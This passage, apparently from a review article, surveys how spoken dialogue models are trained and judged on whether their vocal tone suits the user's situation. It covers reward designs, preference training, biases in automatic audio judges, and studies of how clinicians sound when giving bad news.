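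Before they could use this reward, the researchers had to make the dialogue model's replies more varied. If all eight replies to an angry user are cheerful and score 1, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing. Existing models came close to this because they answered every tone in the same way. Their uniformly poor replies would also have given the reward model no good examples to learn from.

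Supervised training first prepared Kimi-Audio, an openly available dialogue model, for GRPO. To make the training recordings, a language model wrote a suitable reply and described how to say it, a TTS system spoke the reply ten times, and people selected an expressive version. After training on these recordings, Kimi-Audio began to respond differently to different tones, though not reliably. GRPO could then reinforce the better replies.

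According to the paper, the model needs a warm-up on 10 hours of recordings before GRPO. With a 5-hour warm-up, GRPO brought no improvement. With 10 hours, it brought the model level with one that had only supervised training, on about five times as many recordings. With 20 hours, it did better than supervised training on the full 100 hours.

The table compares supervised training with GRPO. Ten listeners who had not seen the guideline rated how naturally the reply followed what the user said.

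| Test material | Judge: supervised | Judge: GRPO | Listeners: supervised | Listeners: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 4.09 | 4.49 | 4.22 | 4.51 |
| Sarcasm | 4.29 | 4.54 | 4.13 | 4.42 |
| Age | 4.39 | 4.50 | 4.19 | 4.32 |
| Gender | 3.53 | 4.24 | 3.81 | 4.38 |
| IEMOCAP | 4.12 | 4.39 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| MELD | 3.31 | 3.93 | 3.41 | 3.86 |

The judge's average score rose roughly 10%, from 3.96 to a reported 4.38, although the six scores in the table average 4.35 after GRPO. The listeners' average rose just under 8%, which is good evidence that the model's replies suited the user better, but weaker evidence that its delivery did. GRPO updated the speech tokens as well as the text, so the reward could change the voice, but every score covers words and voice together. The judge's scores depended little on tone, so better words may account for much of the gain.

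A cascade given the user's true tone as a written label scored 4.73 with the judge, higher than any dialogue model. For these sentences, then, an accurate text label gave a system most of what it needed to know about the user's voice.

### When a rule decides what suits the user

The guideline gives 1 point to a cheerful reply to a sad user and 2 points to a flat one, a ranking few people would object to. Its rules about gender are much harder to defend. A reply that recommends men's products to a woman, or women's products to a man, also gets 1 point. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help choosing gym clothes, and the model recommends tank tops and shorts to a man but sports bras and leggings to a woman.

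A classifier infers the user's gender from their voice, so a woman with a low voice, a transgender user or a man buying a present for his wife could get the wrong recommendations, even from a model that followed the rules perfectly. The mistakes could be more serious in a clinic. If a woman with a low voice asked which cancer screenings she needed, the model might leave out cervical screening. Asking users their gender would be safer, but the guideline reserves its highest score for replies that reflect the user's characteristics.

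Gender is also the category in which GRPO raised the scores most, by 0.71 from the judge and 0.57 from the listeners. The listeners' ratings do not settle whether the rule is good, because they were instructed to pay attention to gender and none of them was the person asking for advice. The training method would work just as well with different rules. These results show that it can teach a model someone's idea of what suits a user, whether or not the user shares that idea.

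Even the rules about emotion have gaps. Under one rule, the model should sound sad when the user is sad, but this kind of mirroring often doesn't help people who feel bad. The rules also depend only on what the user has just said and how they sounded. If the biopsy patient asks about Tuesday in an ordinary voice, this reward favors the same tone as it would for the dental patient.

*EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes more account of the user's situation. Before it replies, the model writes notes on what it hears, what the user may be feeling and needing, and how to help. It then selects a comforting, calm or excited delivery. An AI judge gives each part of the notes a score, and the reward for the notes is:

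$$R = \alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2 g_1 + \alpha_3 s_3 g_1 g_2$$

The scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>3</sub>, each between 0 and 1, are for perception, the user's mental state and the plan for helping. The weights α add up to 1. Each gate *g* is 1 if the corresponding score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are equal and the threshold is 0.6. If the model mistakes fear for anger and gets 0.4 for perception, its total reward is 0.13, even if the rest of its notes are perfect. The model therefore can't earn a high reward for a sensible plan based on a misheard emotion.

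The training also addresses the problem Koduru and colleagues found, in which audio models encode tone but make little use of it. An extra term in the supervised loss rewards the model for attending to the audio while describing it. The share of attention on the audio rose from 1.42% to 3.35%, and the model's accuracy at recognising emotions rose from 65% to 77%.

A separate reward model scores the reply from 0 to 5 for its words and either 0 or 1 for whether the voice suits the user's emotion. To train the voice score, Wang and colleagues had a TTS system speak replies in unsuitable styles, such as an excited or disgusted tone for an unhappy user. "Mismatch" therefore means that the researchers had ruled out the recording's style for that emotion, not that a listener found it unsuitable. Such examples can teach a model to avoid obvious blunders, but they give it little basis for choosing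 between two gentle deliveries that differ in how much bad news they imply.

One of the paper's examples shows why choosing among three styles can be difficult. A user's hands are shaking during a presentation, but then they notice the chief executive nodding and realise it is going well. The model picks the comforting voice. Some people would probably welcome that, while others would want the model to sound excited too.

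Wang and colleagues tested EchoChat on EchoEval, a set of 1,000 lines recorded by 20 professional actors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the replies, giving up to 5 points each for words and voice. EchoChat had the highest score for words, 4.61. Its voice score was 4.65, far above that of Kimi-Audio (3.42), the model it started from, but slightly below those of Qwen3-Omni (4.80) and Covo-Audio (4.75). Three human annotators rated EchoChat's voice slightly above Qwen3-Omni's (4.70 to 4.60), but they heard only 20 samples from each model, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

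The researchers also trained versions of the model with different parts of the method. The scores below combine words and voice.

| Training | Reply score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 7.96 |
| Supervised, with more attention to audio | 8.64 |
| The same, plus rewards for the notes | 8.49 |
| The same, plus the reward for the reply | 9.23 |
| The same, plus both kinds of reward | 9.26 |

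The reward for the reply clearly helped, but adding rewards for the notes made almost no further difference to the reply. The paper does not report separate scores for words and voice in this comparison or test a version without the voice reward, so it cannot show whether rewarding a suitable voice made the voice more suitable.

The system also provides little evidence about crisis calls. When generating the training data, the researchers filtered out queries that contained or implied an intention to self-harm. This precaution is understandable, but it removes some of the conversations in which the choice of voice matters most.

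### Human recordings as the standard

Instead of writing rules about tone, developers can treat the way people spoke in conversation as correct. For *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected dialogues from YouTube, MELD and studio recordings. They used a TTS system designed for dialogue to generate speech from the same words, and labelled the human version as preferred. They also paired stiff, written-style scripts with more conversational versions, both spoken by the same TTS system.

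Their reward model gives a single score to a whole conversation of several turns. It picked the human recording over the synthetic version in 96.6% of test pairs, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.1% for GPT-4o's audio model, and 50% for random guessing. Gemini was slightly better at telling written-style scripts from conversational ones, at 98.8% to 97.2%, probably because the words alone are enough to distinguish them.

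It is unclear whether the reward model has learned anything about how well a voice suits a conversation. People usually speak in a way that suits the conversation, so the model could have learned this from their recordings. But it could also get every pair right by telling human voices from synthetic ones. The training data contains no case in which a person uses the wrong tone or a synthetic voice suits the conversation better. The model judged every YouTube pair correctly, but background noise and recording conditions may have given it additional clues.

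Lu and colleagues reply that their reward model does more than detect signs of synthesis. When tested on three TTS systems that were not used in its training, it still scored the human version higher in 91% to 98% of pairs. A fake-speech detector was right only 38.6% of the time on one of these systems, CosyVoice 2. The reward model also gave higher scores to FireRedTTS-2, which takes the conversation into account, than to two systems that speak each line separately.

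This reply rules out the simplest worry, that the model relies on a flaw specific to one TTS system, but it does not show whether the model rewards speech that fits the conversation or speech that sounds human. The fake-speech detector did well on the other two systems, with 89.9% and 94.5%, so its failure on CosyVoice 2 may be better evidence about that detector than about the reward model. FireRedTTS-2 might have scored higher because its delivery suited the conversation or because it sounded more human in general. Moving a human recording into a different conversation, where its words still made sense but its tone did not fit, would have tested this directly.

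Human listeners judged 20 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the label 76.7% of the time, which adds to the doubt. Twenty pairs give only a rough figure, but the reward model seems to score human recordings higher more consistently than people do. Girard and colleagues' listeners also sometimes preferred to talk to a synthetic agent, and those choices would be marked wrong under a reward that almost always scores the human version higher.

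Lu and colleagues have not yet used the reward to train a dialogue model. They found that the reward depends on the type of recording. The typical YouTube conversation scored about 0.8, while the typical studio conversation scored below zero, even when it was correctly ranked above the synthetic version. A dialogue model trained on this reward might therefore learn to imitate the sound of a YouTube recording.

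In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) used human speech as the standard for training. They had a dialogue model write its own replies to recordings of spontaneous telephone conversations, then speak each reply in ten ways. They used emotion2vec to measure how similar each version was to what the person on the call had said at that point. If the difference was large enough, the most similar version became the preferred one and the least similar the rejected one. This gave 21,600 pairs for DPO.

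The structure of these pairs is close to what training for fit requires. Both versions have the same words, so the comparison concerns only the delivery, and the model receives the conversation so far as input. The label is weaker, because one person's reaction on one call is only one of many that might have suited the other speaker, and the person may have said something quite different from the model's reply. A sympathetic "Oh no, when did that happen?" is a poor guide to how someone should say "I hope it works out." The measure is also doubtful, because emotion2vec did so badly on synthetic speech in Ge and colleagues' tests.

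Arora and colleagues again used emotion2vec, this time to rank five systems by how closely their emotion matched the human speaker's. Training on the emotion pairs alone improved the model's average rank from 2.29 to 1.98. When they combined the emotion pairs with pairs for meaning, sound quality and clarity, the rank worsened to 3.00, worse than before training. They suggest that the reward for meaning favoured safe, generic replies that left less room for emotion. The emotion pairs made up only 13% of the combined data, so the other preferences may have outweighed them. No listener judged whether either model had become more or less suitable.

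The result suggests that a developer building a voice for a clinic could make it suit patients less well by adding a modest number of comparisons about tone to a much larger dataset about accuracy and clarity.

### Preferences that never reach the voice

In some systems, training changes only the words, even when the preferences are about spoken replies. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a dialogue model that produces text and audio tokens in alternating blocks, ten of text followed by fifteen of audio. When the company applied DPO to all of the tokens, the speech and the text no longer matched properly. It therefore left the audio tokens out of the loss. In the DPO formula given earlier, the log-ratio *h*(*y*) then becomes a sum over the text tokens alone:

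$$h_{\text{text}}(y) = \sum_{t \in T} \big[\ell_\theta(t) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(t)\big]$$

Here *T* is the set of positions that hold text tokens. The terms ℓ<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) and ℓ<sub>ref</sub>(*t*) are the log-probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to the token at position *t*, based on the input and all the earlier tokens.

Suppose raters preferred the subdued version of the appointment line to the bright one. Both versions contain the same text tokens, so their log-ratios would be almost identical. They could differ slightly because each text token also depends on the audio before it, but nothing in the loss would make the subdued audio more likely. Preferences could still affect the voice indirectly, for example by training the model to use gentler words, which it then speaks more gently.

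StepFun diluted even this effect by making its final model a weighted average of three versions, with the DPO-trained version given a weight of one-eleventh. Human evaluators rated the final model above two competitors for control of emotion in speech, but this result can hardly be due to the preference training.

*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) investigates why preferences about whole replies can damage the voice. A reply contains many speech tokens, and a single score cannot show which of them made it good or bad. The researchers found that text tokens accounted for most of the training signal, while the signal for speech tokens was weak and erratic. Automatic judges agreed with people less about sound than about meaning. The model's spoken versions also often varied little in quality, leaving no clearly better one to reinforce, much as in *ParaS2S* before the warm-up.

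The researchers' solution applies GRPO only to the text tokens and uses supervised training to keep the speech stable. The balance between the two changes during training. The weight on GRPO before smoothing is

$$\lambda = 0.8 \times \sigma\big(k(R_{\max} - 3)\big) \times \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4}$$

*R* is the set of scores, from 1 to 5, given to four sampled replies, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest score, and *k* controls how sharply the weight rises once that score is above 3. Scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a variance of 4, so the weight can approach 0.8. Scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4 have a variance of 0.25, so the weight is at most 0.05 and nearly all of the learning comes from recorded examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the spoken replies, so the voice can affect the reward, but GRPO uses the reward to change the text.

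The table shows results on VStyle, a test of expressive speech, for two dialogue models. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Training | VITA-Audio: overall | VITA-Audio: empathy | Kimi-Audio: overall | Kimi-Audio: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 4.01 | 2.56 | 3.67 |
| Supervised | 2.59 | 3.42 | 2.71 | 3.65 |
| DPO on all tokens | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 2.43 | 3.95 | 2.65 | 3.88 |
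| WavAlign | 2.91 | 4.44 | 2.90 | 4.15 |

DPO on all tokens seriously harmed both models. DPO on the text tokens alone raised VITA-Audio's empathy score from 4.01 to 4.38, which suggests that the score depends heavily on the words of a reply and not just on how it sounds. The same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided the reward and scored the test, so some of WavAlign's advantage could reflect that model's biases. But human raters also favoured WavAlign. In a blind comparison of 80 pairs of replies, they found its version more natural than the original in 66% of cases and less natural in 20%. Their instructions counted appropriate emotion as part of naturalness, along with prosody and voice quality.

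Training speech tokens on preferences can still be useful. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO on all tokens slightly improved Kimi-Audio, and Yang and colleagues achieved a larger gain with the same starting model on their own test. They had first taught it to vary its replies, used a purpose-built reward model and penalised drift from the original model much more strongly, with a KL weight of 0.2 compared with Chen and colleagues' 0.01. Arora and colleagues also trained directly on comparisons between spoken versions. Leaving speech tokens out of the loss can protect a voice from poor preference data, but a developer with better data about delivery would have to include them.

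Companies have used different kinds of preference data. According to Yang and colleagues, StepFun relied on human feedback, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Omni using a speech recogniser's errors as the preference signal, which rewards clear speech regardless of who is listening. StepFun's account of its DPO stage gives the loss function but not the question that raters answered, so readers cannot tell whether the raters considered tone.

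Preferences from live use could avoid some of the problems with hired raters and written rules, because the person on the call has a real stake in the reply. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (2025) used real conversations between users and a deployed dialogue model. A language model judged transcripts of these conversations to create preference data, and training on this data made the dialogue model more factual, safer and more coherent. However, the users didn't make the judgements themselves, and the transcripts left out how either side sounded.

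## Whether automatic judges can hear that a tone is wrong

Collecting human judgements of speech is slow, because someone has to listen to every take. Much of the training described so far therefore relied on automatic scores, some of them from audio judges, which are models that score or compare recordings of speech. If an audio judge could detect that the bright take of the appointment line is wrong for the biopsy patient, a developer could label far more pairs for fit than any panel of listeners could.

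To recognize that a tone is wrong, an automatic judge has to notice differences in delivery, know which delivery the situation calls for, and base its answer on both. Some studies report that audio judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, while others find that they perform close to chance. Much of this conflict arises because the studies gave their judges very different tasks.

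### Louder, richer and happier clips

In September 2026, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* reported an audit of six judges. Four were specialized models built on Qwen2.5-Omni (two versions of SpeechJudge, UniSRM and SQ-LLM), and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers made pairs of clips that differed in one controlled respect and asked which was better. Five of the judges could compare clips, and the researchers presented every pair to them in both orders. Fifteen people judged a smaller set of pairs.

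The table shows how often the first-named clip won, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Listeners | Judges, average | Judges, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels vs original | 61% | 58% | 54–62% |
| Richer wording vs concise wording | 55% | 71% | 57–85% |
| Happy vs neutral | 41% | 53% | 47–60% |
| Sad vs neutral | 22% | 40% | 33–56% |

In the loudness test, the researchers only amplified a recording, and all five judges favoured the louder version. The listeners did too, so replacing the judge with people would not remove the problem. A subdued take is often quieter than a bright one, so it could lose for that reason alone unless the developer first sets both to the same level.

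The wording test used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one more detailed than the other. Length did not explain the judges' preference for the more detailed sentence, because a concise clip padded with silence won only 41% of the time against the unpadded version. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference, from 70.1% to 69.5%. In a dialogue system, where the words of two replies can differ, a judge with this preference might mark down a short reply like "I'm sorry. Take your time."

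For the emotion test, the researchers took recordings from the Emotional Speech Database and evened out their loudness. Three of the five automatic judges significantly favoured happy speech over neutral. Listeners leaned towards neutral speech over happy, and strongly preferred neutral to sad.

Neither the listeners nor the automatic judges knew who the speech was for. Suppose a developer used DPO to train a model on their labels, without context, starting from equal numbers of sad and neutral takes and with β at 0.5. By the formula used earlier for pooled votes, the judges' labels would cut the share of sad takes to about 31%, and the listeners' labels would cut it to about 7%. The judges' labels would also make happy takes slightly more common than neutral ones.

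The human figures are rough because listeners heard only 15 sad and 15 happy pairs, while each judge compared 200 of each. The 95% confidence interval for sad speech is 13% to 32%, so the dislike of it is clear in this sample. For happy speech the interval is 33% to 49%, and a separate significance test did not rule out chance. The recordings are also acted, and one of the sentences is "One two three, where is your breakfast", which few people would expect to hear said sadly. An actor's sadness also differs from the restrained tone that might suit a biopsy patient.

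The order of the clips may partly explain the judges' milder judgments of sad speech. In the emotion pairs, swapping the two clips shifted SQ-LLM's preference by about 10 percentage points on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 68 and UniSRM's by 80. A judge that always chose the first clip would shift by 100 points, and its average preference would be exactly 50%. Averaging over both orders removes position bias, but it also makes a judge that often ignores the voice look moderate.

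The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the cue that had changed the verdict, so a developer who reads them may still miss bad labels. In the loudness test, none of UniSRM's explanations contained a word such as "loud" or "volume", and about 1% mentioned the sound level in some other way, but all used general terms such as "prosody" or "naturalness". A judge may still have used a cue without mentioning it.

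An automatic judge can describe a voice accurately and still misinterpret it. One version of SpeechJudge gave the neutral reading of the breakfast sentence 9 out of 10 and the sad reading 2. Its explanation correctly described the sad voice as slow, with flat intonation and more pauses, but treated these as signs of a robotic voice. A developer training a slower, quieter voice for bereaved callers would get low scores from this judge for the qualities the training was meant to produce.

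### Reading emotion off the words

A judge that takes the speaker's emotion from the words will miss a wrong tone whenever the words sound ordinary. The three audio models that Koduru and colleagues asked to describe a clip's tone were right only 20% to 54% of the time. The researchers also measured whether the answers followed the sentence or the speaking style:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{W}{W + V}$$

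Here *W* measures how closely the tone the model named depends on the words of the sentence, and *V* how closely it depends on the style of the voice. Both are normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. For Qwen2-Audio, *W* was 0.234 and *V* was 0.006, which gives a leakage of 0.98, so its answers depended far more on the words than on the style. Leakage was 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

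The dataset has many more sentences than styles, which inflates these figures. When the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups to match the seven styles, leakage fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02. The models' ranking stayed the same, but Chroma no longer seemed to depend mainly on the words.

Qwen2.5-Omni did best in this test, which is encouraging because the four specialized judges in the audit build on it. Koduru and colleagues attribute its advantage to its being trained to generate speech as well as text. But it was much better at recognising conspicuous styles than subtle ones. It recognised 94% of whispered clips and 85% of laughing ones, but only 30% of sad ones. In one example it labelled a sad voice "sleepy", apparently detecting the low energy but misclassifying it. A subdued reading of the appointment line is probably more like the sad clips than the whispered ones.

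Newer models have the same weakness. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), from November, tested people and models on clips in which only the voice could reveal whether the speaker was frustrated. The frustration was subtle, and the ten human raters were right only 65.3% of the time. The models were right 48% to 50% of the time on the same clips, no better than chance.

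The researchers also found that frustrated wording made people 13 percentage points more likely to call the speaker frustrated, and the models 42 to 60 points more likely. Adding a frustrated voice to frustrated wording raised the share of "frustrated" answers by 25 points among people and changed it by between −4 and +6 points among the models.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary recordings in which words and voice happened to conflict. They estimated how pleasant, energetic and dominant the words and the voice each were, and used the distance between the two estimates to calculate the probability of a conflict. OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 misidentified the emotion more often in clips with a higher probability of conflict. This held for acted sentences, television dialogue and unscripted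 online monologues, after the researchers allowed for differences between emotions.

The same model reached 91% accuracy on the acted sentences, which were written to express a particular emotion. That figure may overstate how well the model can judge tone, because a wrong tone usually conflicts with the words or the situation, and the model made more mistakes when there was a conflict.

### Where judges agree with people

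The favourable evidence comes mainly from tasks that specify how the speech should sound. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four dialogue models say 20 sentences with detailed instructions to, for example, stress a certain word, change pace or sob. Each judge received the text, the instruction and the recording, and scored the result from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with individual people's scores, compared with 0.60 between people. The correlation for GPT-4o's audio model was only 0.36.

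A second task came closer to testing whether a voice suits its context. The dialogue models received a role-play situation with no style instruction and had to work out how to speak. Gemini's scores correlated with human evaluators' scores at 0.32, while the evaluators' scores correlated with one another at 0.25. Chiang and colleagues conclude that Gemini is at least as good as a human evaluator on this task.

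That conclusion is reasonable if the alternative is a single human rater, but a single rater is an easy standard to meet when people agree so little. If raters share an underlying opinion and their errors are independent, a judge whose scores matched that opinion exactly would correlate with one rater at the square root of the agreement between raters, or about 0.77 for the instructions and 0.50 for the role-plays. Gemini therefore reached about 83% of the possible correlation on the instructions and 63% on the role-plays. Both percentages are approximate because they rest on four raters and 80 recordings per task.

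The role-play correlation may also overstate the judge's ability, because the dialogue models varied widely in quality. People's average style ratings for them ranged from 2.28 to 3.39. A judge could get part of that correlation by recognising the better models, even if it could not tell which of two good deliveries suited a scene.

Specialized training can improve a judge. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one, SageLM, on about 325,000 examples, each with two spoken replies. It agreed with people 82.8% of the time, about 26 percentage points more than other audio models but only about 7 points more than a system in which GPT-4o read only transcripts. The second gap was probably small because four of the five qualities SageLM judges, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, concern the words.

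The judge's training labels for voice are less suited to sensitive conversations. In one example, a user announces a million-dollar lottery win. The preferred reply sounds surprised, and the rejected one sounds neutral or sad. The researchers generated the labels using rules that counted a neutral voice as wrong whenever the target was an emotion. That makes sense for a lottery winner, but a judge trained this way could learn to rate restrained voices below expressive ones. The judge also receives the user's side of the conversation as text, so it cannot consider the user's tone.

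Ratings from listeners can replace such rules. *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners* (2026) describes a judge trained first on synthetic labels and then, through GRPO, on human ones. Its agreement with listeners averaged 77.8 across four perceptual qualities, compared with 52.6 for Step-Audio 2 mini, a general audio model. Supervised training on the human ratings alone gave 68.3. Human labels therefore seem to help more when a judge has already been trained on synthetic ones, although these ratings concern how a voice sounds and not whether it suits a situation.

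*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers compared seven general audio models with human raters on a broad set of TTS tests. The models, which they call "verification-dependent" judges, agreed with people most when a test had a checkable answer, such as whether the voice had read a number correctly. On expressive speech, the average correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 after the researchers removed the tests in which the text or an instruction made the intended emotion explicit.

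The earlier results are compatible because Chiang and colleagues told the judge what to listen for, while the models judging the frustration clips had nothing to check the voice against. According to Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), which announced the same benchmark, the judges sometimes seemed to infer emotion from clues in the text, and agreement was weakest on open-ended questions such as whether a voice suited an acting role. Hume AI built the benchmark and sells voice evaluation and human preference data, so it benefits from the conclusion that judges cannot replace listeners, but the studies of tone recognition independently support that conclusion.

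### Judging a voice against its situation

The tests so far mostly measure what a voice sounds like. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) included a test of whether the tone is right for the words. They had a TTS system read emotional sentences in the wrong emotion, for example saying "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight" in a euphoric voice. Three linguists marked whether each clip's tone was appropriate. The final test set had 46 clips, half of them appropriate.

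The table shows how closely two kinds of automatic scorer followed the linguists. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Scorer and question | With transcript | Without transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked about naturalness | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked about emotional appropriateness | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| UTMOSv2, which predicts listeners' ratings | – | −0.06 |

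Only the two results in the middle row are statistically significant. None of the automatic quality predictors in the study detected the mismatch, so a developer who ranked takes with one of them could mark the euphoric reading as preferred. Gemini 3.5 Flash could detect it with the right prompt. If it marked half the clips as faulty, an agreement of 0.46 would mean it was right about 73% of the time. The three other audio judges had no significant results on this dimension under any prompt.

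The result is modest even though the test was easy. Most errors of tone are less blatant than a euphoric voice announcing a death, and Bamgbose and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound. The linguists agreed only moderately, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The sentence about the dog also tells the judge what has happened, whereas a judge of the appointment line would have to combine the voice with the patient's file.

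In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether judges can match a reply to the emotion in a user's voice. They had a TTS system speak each of 189 user sentences in two emotions, and wrote one suitable reply for each emotion. In the normal version of the task, the judge hears one of the two recordings and chooses between the replies. In the matching version, it hears both recordings and decides which reply belongs to which. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions.

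| Judge | One context | One context, told to attend to tone | Both contexts, told to attend to tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0% | 47.1% | 54.1% |

The Gemini models could use the difference in tone, but they often failed to do so when they heard only one version. To find out why, the researchers asked each judge to name the user's emotion, and separately gave it the emotion in writing and asked it to choose a reply. On items where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when it had to do both at once. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

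Five human annotators did the one-context version on a sample of items, and their accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%. They did better on longer conversations, in which a user becomes frustrated at one of two points and the right reply has to address the cause. The annotators scored 88% to 92% on these, while no automatic judge scored above 54.5% when it heard one version at a time. This gap matters for sensitive conversations, where the right tone often depends on something said several minutes earlier.

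Miller and colleagues used candidate replies with different words, so a judge could pass by working out how the user felt and choosing the more suitable text, without judging how either reply was spoken. With the appointment line, the words would be the same, so the judge would have to hear the difference between two deliveries.

A related approach avoids the difficulty with sound by converting it into text. Chandra, Miller and Ravichandran (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, gave a text model written descriptions based on acoustic measurements, and the model agreed with human raters more than audio models did. The judge in *ParaS2S* worked similarly, although a description of the reply's tone barely improved its agreement with experts. Such a judge can use only what the description includes. If the description lists only average pitch and speaking rate, the judge cannot detect that the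 voice paused too long before "Tuesday".

A judge that processes the sound directly can do worse than one that reads a transcript. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested safety judges on 24,000 artificial dialogues, each with one unsafe turn in a category such as harassment or self-harm. They measured how far each judge's safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell for the severity level it detected least well, so a larger drop meant better detection. The score fell by 0.457 for a text model with accurate transcripts and by 0.280 for the best of the three audio judges in the main comparison. The text model's drop shrank to 0.282 when it used a speech recogniser's transcripts, even though only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns were wrong.

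Adding audio to the transcript helped some judges and made others less reliable. The researchers then reversed short stretches of the sound, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and loudness pattern. Some effects of prosody remained, so the judges were responding to more than the words. The direction and size of the effects varied between judges, and the researchers concluded that "Prosody is measurable, but not automatically useful". The unsafe content here was mostly in the words, which favours the text model, but a clinic could not assume that an audio judge would notice a distressed caller who used calm words.

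### Which labels a judge can supply

A judge does not have to be right every time to be useful for training. Suppose that 90% of listeners would prefer the subdued take on bereavement calls, and that a judge reproduces a listener's choice 65% of the time, with its errors spread at random. The judge would then prefer the subdued take in 62% of comparisons:

$$0.90 \times 0.65 + 0.10 \times 0.35 = 0.62$$

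With β at 0.5 and both takes equally likely at the start, a model trained on these labels would use the subdued take about 73% of the time in bereavement, compared with 99% if it had learned from the listeners themselves. Training on these labels would still move the model toward the right take, but less strongly. A lower β could make up some of the difference, at the risk of the damage to speech described earlier.

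The errors in these studies are systematic, however. A judge that relies on the words will pick the same take of the appointment line whether the call concerns a dental cleaning or a biopsy, and one that scores happy voices higher will pick the bright take in both cases. Labelling more pairs with such a judge would only reinforce these biases in the model.

For now, an automatic judge can reasonably check whether a take follows an explicit instruction, at least when the style is easy to hear. A good one can also flag gross mismatches, such as a death announced euphorically, if it has the transcript and is asked directly about tone. Perhaps a quarter of its answers are wrong even on such obvious cases, so people should check the takes it flags and a sample of those it passes. The developer should also even out loudness and present every pair to the judge in both orders.

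Side-by-side matching may extend this. A developer could give a judge both takes of the appointment line and both patients' situations, then ask which take belongs to which patient. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91% in Miller and colleagues' test, which makes this worth trying, but the question forces the judge to assign one take to each patient even if the same take would suit both, or neither would suit the biopsy patient. This method could help sort pairs that people already know contain one suitable take for each situation.

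People still need to label pairs when the words do not reveal the situation, when the right tone depends on earlier turns, or when both takes are restrained and differ only in how much worry they convey. These people also need to know the context, because the labels from listeners who heard sad and neutral clips without it would have trained a voice away from sadness more strongly than the judges' labels. Before using a judge on such pairs, a developer could have it compare the same two takes for the dental patient and for the biopsy patient, and check whether its choice changes when the choices of listeners who know the context do.

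Newer models may pass that check. In Miller and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro scored about five percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both versions of the task. But its score of 65% with one context was still much closer to chance than to the best human annotator's score.

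## What a fitting voice is in a sensitive conversation, and who can say

Anyone who labels takes of the appointment line for the biopsy patient needs some idea of what a good take should do. It might calm the patient, show that the clinic understands their position, or just give the date without hinting at the result. These aims can conflict, and a voice that soothes one patient may sound pitying to another. Studies of doctors, counsellors and emergency dispatchers offer some guidance, but most describe how professionals sound or how bystanders rate them, and few measure how a voice affects the person being spoken to.

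### How doctors and counsellors sound

Oncology staff tend to speak more slowly when giving bad news. *Voice analysis during bad news discussion in oncology* (McHenry, Parker and colleagues, 2011) used recordings of real visits to compare how 12 doctors and physician assistants gave bad news with how they made neutral remarks. Averaging the figures for individual speakers gives about 196 words a minute for neutral remarks and 164 for bad news. Average pitch fell from 165 to 155 hertz. Ten of the 12 slowed down (the paper's text says eleven), and eight lowered their pitch.

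The researchers then filtered out the words and played the recordings to 27 graduate students in a voice disorders class. The students rated the bad-news speech as slightly more caring, at 3.66 out of 7 compared with 3.42. For half the speakers, the ratings did not differ significantly. One speaker sounded more caring in the bad-news clips even though their pitch and speed were almost the same, so other features, such as pauses or intonation, must also matter.

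The neutral remarks included scheduling information, so "Your appointment is confirmed for Tuesday" would have counted as neutral. The study shows how staff sound when they tell a patient that treatment has failed. That voice is a poor model for a call to a patient still waiting for results.

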